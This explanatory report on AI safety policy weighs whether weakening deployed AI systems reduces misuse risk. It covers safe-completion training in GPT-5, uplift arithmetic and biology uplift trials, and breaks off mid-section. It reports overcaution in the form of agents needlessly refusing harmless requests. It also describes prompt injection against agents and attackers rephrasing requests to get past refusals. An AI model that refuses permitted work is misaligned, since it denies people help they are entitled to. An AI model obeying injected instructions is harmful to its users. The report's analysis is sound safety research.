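# Does weakening an AI system reduce risk or only quality?

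## Ways to weaken an AI system and how to tell whether risk falls

Companies that offer AI models to the public check many requests for signs of danger. They can answer a risky-looking request in full, refuse it outright with no substantive answer, or weaken the response by giving less detail, using a less capable model, removing tools, or allowing the model less time to work. Weakening (or degrading) an AI system means deliberately reducing what it can do once people are using it, short of refusing. Developers do this because many people who send risky-looking requests have good reasons for asking. Whether weakening makes anyone safer or only makes the product worse depends on the kind of harm, what else the person can use, and which parts of the work the weakened system still does well.

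Suppose a user pastes in the code of a program that runs a company's web server and asks the model to find its security flaws and write a working demonstration of each. The server's administrator needs this done before an intruder does it, but an intruder would word the request the same way. Such work is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger, flags the request. The developer then has at least these options.

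| Response | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Full answer | The flaws, with working demonstration code |
| Less detail | The kinds of flaw present and how to fix them, without the code |
| Weaker model | An answer from a less capable model, which may miss the subtler flaws |
| No tools | Advice from reading the code, with no ability to run or test anything |
| Shorter run | Whatever the model finds before it reaches a set limit |
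| Human approval | The full work, with a pause for a person's consent before each risky action |
| Vetted access | The full answer, if the developer has checked who the user is and why they ask |
| Refusal | No substantive answer |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the less detailed kind of answer, using a method it calls safe-completion training. In a fallback, a classifier flags a request to a stronger model and a less capable model answers it instead, as Anthropic arranged for Claude Fable 5. The limit on a run is often a token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and produce on a task, and therefore how long it can think and work. A weakened system's residual capability is whatever it can still do towards a harmful end. If the person asking was the administrator, the request was harmless, so the flag was a false positive and everything the weaker answer leaves out is lost work.

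### Misuse, accidents and attacks on agents

The web server request raises a worry about the user, but harm can also start elsewhere, and a measure that works well against one kind can work badly against another. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an agent that operated a web browser for its user, separates three sources of harm: a user who wants something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a hostile website. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending email, over many steps. A hostile website may carry a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user.

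People who mean harm rephrase, try again and go to other suppliers. Giving them less detail or a weaker model hinders them only to the extent that they cannot fill the gap themselves. Asking for the user's approval does nothing, since the user is the one who wants the harm done. OpenAI relied mainly on refusal to stop such users. Operator refused 97% of the harmful tasks in an internal test of actions such as buying illicit goods, but it also refused many harmless requests. On ChatGPT's standard test, it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, against 90% for GPT-4o, the model underneath it. A later Operator, built on the model o3, refused more harmful tasks and fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *o3 cua system card* gives a refusal rate of 100% for illicit activities, up from 97%, while needless refusals on agent tasks fell from 30% to 13%.

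Accidents happen without anyone trying to get around a safeguard. OpenAI ran Operator without protections on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to set, and found 13 errors, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask before finalising an action such as a purchase or an email, and estimates that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. Approval works against accidents because the user wants the mistake caught. A weaker model may well make more mistakes, so falling back to one to reduce misuse could raise the accident rate.

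In a prompt injection, the user's request is innocent, but the agent encounters hostile text while carrying it out. Refusing the request or answering more vaguely would make the agent less useful to the victim without protecting anyone. Restricting what the agent can do limits the damage. An agent that cannot send email cannot forward the user's inbox to a stranger, even if the hidden text fools it completely. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, also helps by limiting which files and networks it can reach. The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, groups these attacks with misunderstandings, such as an assistant deleting every file when the user asks it to clean up the desktop. Both lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal, but an attacker chooses the most damaging action available, whereas nobody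 chooses the harm a misunderstanding causes. A low average error rate is therefore much less reassuring for attacks than for accidents.

### Uplift, and the two comparisons it requires

An intruder whom the developer refuses still has search engines, manuals, ready-made software and other AI models. These include open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with the other tools available to them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

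U = performance with the AI system ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means no gain, and a ratio of 5 means the person does five times as well. If people could not do the task at all before, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a separate warning sign. They want every study to include at least three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The AI-only group shows whether the people contributed anything or only passed on the system's output. Vaccaro and colleagues object that testers usually stop once a model has produced something dangerous, and rarely measure what a motivated person could have done without it. A study of weakening also needs a group of people using the weakened system.

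*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that safety researchers mostly use "uplift" for gains that create risk, while others use it for any improvement in human performance. A developer who weakens a system hopes to remove the uplift it gives an intruder, but may also remove the uplift it gives an administrator doing useful work.

The risk from a weakened system should be compared with two other figures: the risk if the system had answered in full and the risk if it had refused. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar calculation. It estimates expected damage with no AI assistant, with an unrestricted assistant and with a safeguarded one, and defines uplift as the safeguarded figure minus the no-assistant figure. A refusal that the user cannot get around leaves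 risk at roughly the no-assistant level, which is seldom zero. Developers will nearly always find that weakening reduces risk if they compare it only with answering in full, and will tend to find that it increases risk if they compare it only with refusing. Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commit in its *Safety & Security Chapter* to report risk with their safeguards in place alongside risk from the model at full capability. These reports allow a comparison with answering in full, but they do not establish whether refusing would have been safer.

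### A chain of steps

The simplest way to put numbers on this is to multiply:

expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. Clymer and colleagues add time, defining risk as R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the expected number of attempts, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. They model safeguards as a delay. Someone who asks an unrestricted assistant Q questions a day needs r/Q days to ask r questions. With a safeguarded assistant, the same person needs r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time lost evading the safeguards. The delay term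 represents refusals reasonably well, but it does not capture weakened answers, which arrive at once and are simply worse. Clymer and colleagues do, however, grade each response on a scale from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted assistant).

Weakening an AI system mainly affects a harmful project's chance of success. Many harmful projects succeed only if every step works. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is the product of the chances at each step. The figures below are invented and assume a project with five steps.

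| Chance at each step | Chance that the whole attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 at all five (no help) | 3% |
| 0.9 at all five (full help) | 59% |
| 0.7 at all five (weaker help) | 17% |
| 0.9 at four, 0.5 at the fifth | 33% |
| 0.9 at four, 0.05 at the fifth | 3% |

Out of 100 attempts, about 59 succeed with full help from the AI system, 17 with weaker help and three with none. Weakening the help thus removes three quarters of the successes the system had added, but still leaves an attacker more than five times as likely to succeed as refusal would. A developer could accurately publish either figure.

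If an AI system withholds help at only one step of ordinary difficulty, the attacker still succeeds 33% of the time, about twice as often as with weaker help throughout. Withholding help at one step reduces risk much more when that step is very hard to complete unassisted. If the attacker's chance of completing it alone is 0.05, the chance of completing the whole chain is 3%, and even perfect help with the other four steps could not raise that above 5%. Help with the hard step alone adds more risk than this, because raising its chance of success from 0.05 to 0.9 while the other four stay at 0.5 gives an overall chance of 5.6%.

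The hardest step therefore matters most. A system that gives mediocre help with every step, raising the chance of completing the hard one to 0.7, leaves the attacker a 17% chance of success. A system that helps fully with everything except the hard step leaves a 3% chance, and may well be more useful to honest users too. The uplift ratio alone doesn't show this difference. Full help with four steps multiplies the attacker's chance of success by about ten whether the chance of completing the fifth is 0.5 or 0.05, but the attacker succeeds one time in three in the first case and one time in thirty in the second.

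Researchers who study real threats have come to similar conclusions. In the biosecurity model of *Who Should We Fear More* (*Health Security*), the most difficult step is the main limit on what an attacker can do. When an attack requires fewer steps, it quickly becomes more likely to come from less capable attackers, who are far more numerous. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical attack chains, then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. They think the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it reduces what those stages require. Finding a previously unknown flaw in software, for instance, has traditionally taken experts months.

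### Where the arithmetic misleads

The most obvious problem is that attackers can retry. An attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt has nearly an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If only the hard step needs repeating, 14 tries with a 5% chance each give better than even odds. A step is a real barrier only when failure has consequences for the attacker, such as lost money, lost time or exposure. The number of attempts therefore needs monitoring too. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattack and found that no single factor drove the added risk. AI contributed through more attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and larger damage. In the invented example, an attacker with weaker help who can try four times as often regains everything the weakening took away.

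Attackers may also get around the hard step by taking another route, buying in the missing skill or using another company's model for that step alone. If they no longer need the fifth step in the chain, full help with the other four gives them a 66% chance of success. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt this way as AI changes what each stage costs, so a bottleneck that a developer identified last year may have moved to another stage.

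The steps are also not independent, because attackers who are skilled at one tend to be skilled at the next. Suppose half of all attackers have a 0.9 chance at every step and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each step is 0.5, as in the first row of the table, but about 30% of attempts succeed instead of 3%, and the skilled half accounts for nearly all the successes. The steps also draw on the same limited time. *O-Ring Automation*, an economics paper by Gans and Goldfarb on work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, shows that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend the saved time on the rest. An attacker can do the same. If help with four easy steps frees enough effort to raise the chance at the hard step from 0.05 to 0.15, the overall chance of success triples to about 10%, even though the system gave no help with the hard step itself.

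Even careful estimates have wide margins of error. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used case studies, interviews and a forecasting survey to build a six-parameter chain for one narrow scenario. His 90% range for the yearly probability of such an attack without AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Such chains are better for showing which step or assumption a safety claim depends on than for estimating the size of the risk.

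### Graduated responses before 2025

The idea that developers should prepare something between full service and withdrawal is older than most of the systems that now use it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, asked what a company should do when testing before release has missed a danger. They listed five kinds of response:

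- restrictions on particular users, such as blocking some or keeping a list of approved ones
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities or features, among them output filters, limits on autonomy and a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once)
- restrictions on use, including bans on high-stakes applications and limits on tools
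- shutdown, from withdrawal from the market to destruction of the system.

Under the paper's proposal, developers would combine these measures to suit the threat. In one of its hypothetical incidents, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some people then use the agents for political destabilisation and the theft of trade secrets. The company restores the cap for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work. This reduces the number of attempts in the formula but doesn't change the quality of each answer. A filter on dangerous outputs affects the chance of success, and a limit on autonomy can affect the damage.

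O'Brien and colleagues favoured partial measures largely because shutting a model down can do so much damage. It can break the products that customers have built on the model and send them to competitors, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. Companies would find it harder to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use. O'Brien and colleagues argued that developers will actually use a less disruptive and more targeted response as a precaution. The paper's main limit, which they acknowledge, is that the restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model's files are public.

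A later, related report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), places the measures on a spectrum and adds that they need thresholds set in advance and continuous monitoring. The European Commission's 2025 code lists similar examples of safety measures, including training a model to refuse certain requests or "provide unhelpful responses", and limiting access to vetted users. O'Brien and colleagues had planned mainly for emergencies, but Operator's confirmations, a restriction of the same kind, were part of its ordinary service from the first day.

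### Four questions for any weakened system

To tell whether weakening an AI system reduces risk, evaluators have to measure what harm remains possible. They have to account for retries and for the hardest step that the weakened system still helps with, and compare the results with those for full service and for refusal. For accidents and prompt injections, they should examine what the agent can still access.

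Useful work is lost through false positives and through weaker service to people whom the classifier flagged for understandable reasons. An administrator who receives a list of flaws without demonstrations loses some useful help, but less than one who receives a refusal.

If an open-weight model or a competitor offers the same help, determined attackers lose little when a system is weakened, and the drop in quality mainly affects people who keep using the weakened system. If nobody else offers that help, even modestly reducing it at the hard step of an attack may lower risk considerably.

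Users can tell when a system refuses, but a weakened answer can look complete. If an administrator gets a short list of a server's security flaws and isn't told that a weaker model wrote it, they may conclude that the server has no others. A notice prevents that mistake, but an intruder who sees it will also know to rephrase the request or try another provider.

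## Giving less detailed answers: safe-completion training in GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT to either fully answer a risky-looking request or refuse it, depending on whether the user seemed to mean harm. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began training its models to judge their answer instead of the request, and to give as much help as OpenAI's safety policies allow. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this safe-completion training and compares it with the older method.

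In the paper's main example, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, along with the chance of a misfire, and tells the model to be concise. A fireworks display technician might need this information, but so might someone building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse, treated the question as a technical one and answered in full, with calculated values and a list of parts. When the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 refused in a single sentence.

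GPT-5 gave a partial answer to the first version. It told the user that it would not supply the values or the misfire calculation, and explained why. It then pointed to the safety standards for professional displays, the manufacturer's data sheet and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier or a calculation template with the numbers left blank. A technician can get the missing values from the data sheet, so the omission is only a minor inconvenience to them. The example doesn't show whether it would hinder a bomb-maker any more than that, which depends on what else they can get.

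Yuan and colleagues call refusal training brittle because it depends so heavily on how the user words the request. Someone who means harm can look for an innocent phrasing, and an honest person who words a question clumsily is refused. In fields such as virology, policy writers must choose between refusing many legitimate questions and risking dangerous answers. Training based on the output instead should make rephrasing less useful to an attacker, because the dangerous details are the same however they are requested.

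### The two stages of training

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about a written safety policy before answering. Every training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification that defines which answers are safe.

In the supervised stage, the model learns from worked examples. OpenAI attaches the specification to a prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the reasoning and the answer. Another model, which can also see the specification, filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the specification from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the policy for itself. The examples teach it three ways to respond:

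- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a general answer without working instructions, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it
- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, if the model cannot safely help even in part.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes its own answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One scoring model gives each answer a safety score s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward r is the product of the two:

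r = h × s

The scores below are invented, for four possible answers to the fireworks question.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the values and a parts list | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Rough values, no parts list | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The full answer is the most useful of the four, but its reward is zero. If OpenAI had added the two scores instead of multiplying them, that answer's reward would have been 0.95, almost as much as the 1.10 for a bare refusal. Multiplying the scores also discourages bare refusals, because an unhelpful answer gets little reward however safe it is.

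However, the formula can reward an answer that violates the safety policy. For example, an answer with a minor violation that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.63, slightly more than the general guidance in the table. How often training rewards such answers depends on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Its models previously refused any request that sought, or looked too much like, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new threshold of "meaningful facilitation", an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not detailed instructions or help with troubleshooting. If a user makes harmful intent plain, for instance by saying they want to blow up a building, the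 model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

This threshold resembles uplift, but the model has to apply it without knowing what the person can already do or find elsewhere.

### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, changing only the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. Those two models differ in many other ways, including general ability, so only the first comparison isolates the effect of the safety training.

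The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and marked each answer safe or unsafe under the relevant policy. It also rated the safe answers for helpfulness, from 1 (a bare refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 4 (a full, detailed answer).

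In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made little difference to safety on benign prompts and improved it on dual-use prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on both. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point, while safety stayed about the same overall and fell slightly on requests for illicit help. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3 whatever the prompt's apparent intent. Its safety advantage was 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

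The unsafe answers that remained with safe-completion training tended to be less serious. A model graded the harm of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the result could be and how likely it was, and the grades shifted lower in both comparisons. Yuan and colleagues suggest that, in the controlled comparison, the extra failures on malicious requests about illicit activity were mostly of low severity.

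The biology case study used 620 prompts. Many asked for information that could be dangerous in full detail, and some only looked risky and were included to catch needless refusals. In the controlled comparison, the two models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderate or high in harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages don't measure how often either model gave unsafe answers.

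Yuan and colleagues also gave human reviewers 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, each with a pair of answers to compare. The answers appeared in random order without the models' names, and three to five people judged each pair.

| Model | Answers that reviewers rated safe | Pairs in which its answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
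| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four grades, was a third lower with safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. When reviewers had to weigh safety and helpfulness together, they usually preferred the safe-completion answers.

### What the graders did not measure

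The automatic safety grade measures whether an answer broke OpenAI's policy. Training rewarded compliance with the same kind of policy, so some improvement on this measure was to be expected. Because the severity grader and the human reviewers were not given the policy, their agreement with the main result makes it considerably more convincing.

The automatic grader's average helpfulness score covers only safe answers, so it excludes o3's full answer to the fireworks question, even if the person asking was a technician who needed every figure. The average therefore misses much of the help that users lose when a model starts withholding details. The reviewers' comparison includes unsafe answers and still favours GPT-5, but the reviewers were judging answers to other people's requests and had no fireworks display of their own to prepare.

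The large gain on malicious prompts is also less informative than it seems. The grader gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and a concrete alternative 3, so a model can gain a point or more just by adding advice to its refusals, without helping anyone do what they asked. Some of the benefit probably does reach honest users, because the model that sorted the prompts was cautious and labelled some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

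The results are graders' estimates of harm, not measurements of uplift, because nobody in these experiments tried to use the answers. The prompts also came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the results do not show how well a determined person would do by rephrasing a question many times.

### Short answers, general answers and missing steps

A less detailed answer, in OpenAI's sense, leaves out actionable details but may still be long. The user in the fireworks example asked for a concise reply, and o3 gave a compact calculation and a parts list that contained everything needed. GPT-5's answer ran to well over a hundred words but left out every value the user had asked for. Similarly, an administrator with a vulnerable web server may need only the name of the right update, which fits on one line but could be missing from a long essay on server security. A cap on the length of answers would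 therefore be a poor safeguard, because it would remove explanation that honest users want and could leave the actionable part in place.

A general answer can be dangerous too. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request for help with the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use request. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, graded the answers. On the dual-use prompts, it judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones. When a model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task, only 19% of its answers were judged unsafe.

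Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without instructions can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. Across the 20 models, safety was more consistent on requests for plans and procedures than on requests for explanations or troubleshooting, where a description of what goes wrong may contain the useful hint. The 58% shows that a developer cannot treat a general answer as proof of safety. It does not show that removing detail makes answers more dangerous, since models may give their general answers mainly to the riskier prompts. GPT-5's fireworks answer stayed general about firing circuits and also offered safer tasks, such as the supplier's checklist. Of these two approaches, the results support offering safer tasks.

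GPT-5.4 had the best overall score in the test, which counted helpfulness only when an answer was safe. It scored 0.56 out of 1, and the average was 0.42. When it failed, it could often judge what kind of answer was appropriate but didn't give that answer. Uppaal and colleagues showed it the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer each one called for, and it often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

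Wording still mattered. On average, a model answered all five phrasings of a dual-use request safely in 53% of the sets, answered some safely and others unsafely in 25%, and answered all five unsafely in the rest. These averages cover models from many developers, so they are weak evidence about safe-completion training, but they show that rephrasing can still help an attacker considerably. The grades are also rough. On a four-point scale of harm from 0 to 3, the automatic grader's scores for dual-use prompts differed from the average human rating by 0.78, while a single human rater typically differed from the others by 0.56. The prompts were synthetic, written by GPT-5.4, and each test consisted of a single question and answer.

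### How users respond to partial answers

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on partial answers. In that study, 480 people in the United States gave 3,840 ratings of chatbot answers. Each participant saw eight questions with prewritten answers, imagined a harmless motive for four and a malicious one for the other four, and rated every answer on seven-point scales. The table gives the average difference in rating from a full answer.

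| Type of answer | Helpfulness | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague partial answer | −1.42 | +1.11 | −0.94 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | +2.85 | −2.63 |

Partial answers reduced perceived helpfulness less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the pattern was similar for satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. The motive participants had to imagine explained almost none of the variation in most ratings.

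The result does not apply directly to GPT-5. Zheng and colleagues made their partial answers deliberately vague and did not disclose that the chatbot was withholding anything. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 stated what it would not provide and then offered alternatives, so its answer falls between the partial answer and the refusal with an alternative. It would probably have scored lower than −1.42 suggests. The vague answers concealed the withholding, yet participants rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. A developer who chose a style of answer from user ratings alone could therefore mislead people, and this problem is more serious when a company weakens answers in secret.

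The questions were also mild, such as how vaccines work or what experiments people can do with household chemicals. Participants were playing a role and had no work that depended on the answer. The study measured how people felt about getting a partial answer, and a technician who needs a specific value may be less forgiving.

Zheng and colleagues found that the nine language models they tested rarely gave partial answers without being told to. They also found that six models that score answers, including five of the kind developers use in training, often ranked partial answers last. OpenAI's reward explicitly credits indirect helpfulness, which partly corrects this.

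### Safe-completion training in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, on requests for illicit help. OpenAI credits the new training for this improvement. The model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's researchers judged the exploitative answers to be of low severity. Safe-completion training isn't an obvious cause of the decline, because it had improved safety on malicious hate prompts in the controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues.

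OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure of how the model handles harmful requests. The card reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation, and that it improved on both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in handling harmful requests safely while remaining helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI built these tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated the rate of disallowed content in typical traffic by having the model rewrite the last reply in recent conversations.

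The safe completion rate records whether the model's response and actions stayed within policy, so a flat refusal and a careful partial answer both count as successes. The separate measure of helpfulness on legitimate requests helps detect a model that simply refuses more. None of these later comparisons isolates the effect of the training method, because each new model also differs from the last in other ways. The controlled experiment of 2025 remains the best evidence of that effect.

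Partial answers may also add up, because someone can ask several modest questions and combine the replies into more help than the model would have given at once. Consistently withholding the hard step of a project reduces this risk, since partial answers to the easy steps do not supply it. OpenAI has also begun to look beyond single requests. In tests on self-harm and violence, it ran Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. It also trained Astra to refuse requests on a wider range of dual-use subjects from users whom OpenAI's systems flag as potentially high risk.

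This brings back some of the judgement about users that safe-completion training had moved away from, though it now draws on more than the wording of one request. Honest users who ask many questions about security or biology may be misjudged as risky. If someone spreads their questions across several companies' models, each company will see only part of the pattern.

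## How much partial help matters: trials with novices and experts in biology

Unlike the GPT-5 comparisons, trials in biology measure how far people get on difficult tasks with an AI model's help. Most compare people using AI models with people using only the internet, so they show how much help a developer could take away. A few compare a weaker model with a stronger one, which comes closer to testing the effect of weakening a model.

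### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus, in this case a harmless type, from a known genetic sequence.

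Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

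The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages across four of the tasks, and at 21 of those stages the AI group had a higher completion rate. When they pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

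These results are good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but they don't rule out a moderate one. If the effect on completion was small, weakening those models, or even having them refuse, would have prevented few successes among these novices. The extra progress could matter more to someone who has more than eight weeks or can find a skilled person to finish the work.

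### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more with tasks that required no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The research came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, either used AI throughout or used only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

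With AI, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts without AI scored 31%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to them.

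Novices also failed to get the most out of the models. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25% with AI, while a model alone scored 49%.

Novices did no better with AI on one long virology problem, scoring 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the main published paper on the subject, so nobody had to search for it. The result is less certain because the models refused some requests and a section of the instructions was missing. If the explanation is right, a less detailed answer that names the right paper could still provide much of the help.

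The study also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past its safeguards. This figure may overstate how easy that was, because participants may not have mentioned every refusal, and at least one of the tests leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a refusal often hinders a determined user less than a plausible wrong answer, since a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They did not test this comparison, and a plausible wrong answer would also mislead a student with a harmless question.

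### Why help on paper may fail at the bench

The two studies used models of the same generation, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help people much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Test scores had given a different impression, with o3 outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

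Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A novice has to learn to keep samples sterile and to recognise healthy cells by sight. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

Novices also have trouble noticing mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have spotted the errors before placing an order.

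Asking a model good questions also takes knowledge. Experts write the questions in biology tests, using precise technical terms, but a novice has to work out what to ask. In the cell-growing task, participants who used the models more did not succeed more often. Hong and colleagues think more practice with AI might have helped.

A real project would be harder than the trial in some respects, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It would be easier in others, because the trial barred participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions or asking anyone for help. Models have also improved since the trial. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the weaker model that answers instead is newer than any of the models these novices used. It could therefore give more help than Active Site's participants got from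 models at full strength.

### Generalists, specialists and the same model

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes trials with more knowledgeable people. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Fable 5 is the version with safeguards for general use. In one trial, six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and the other three were general microbiologists.

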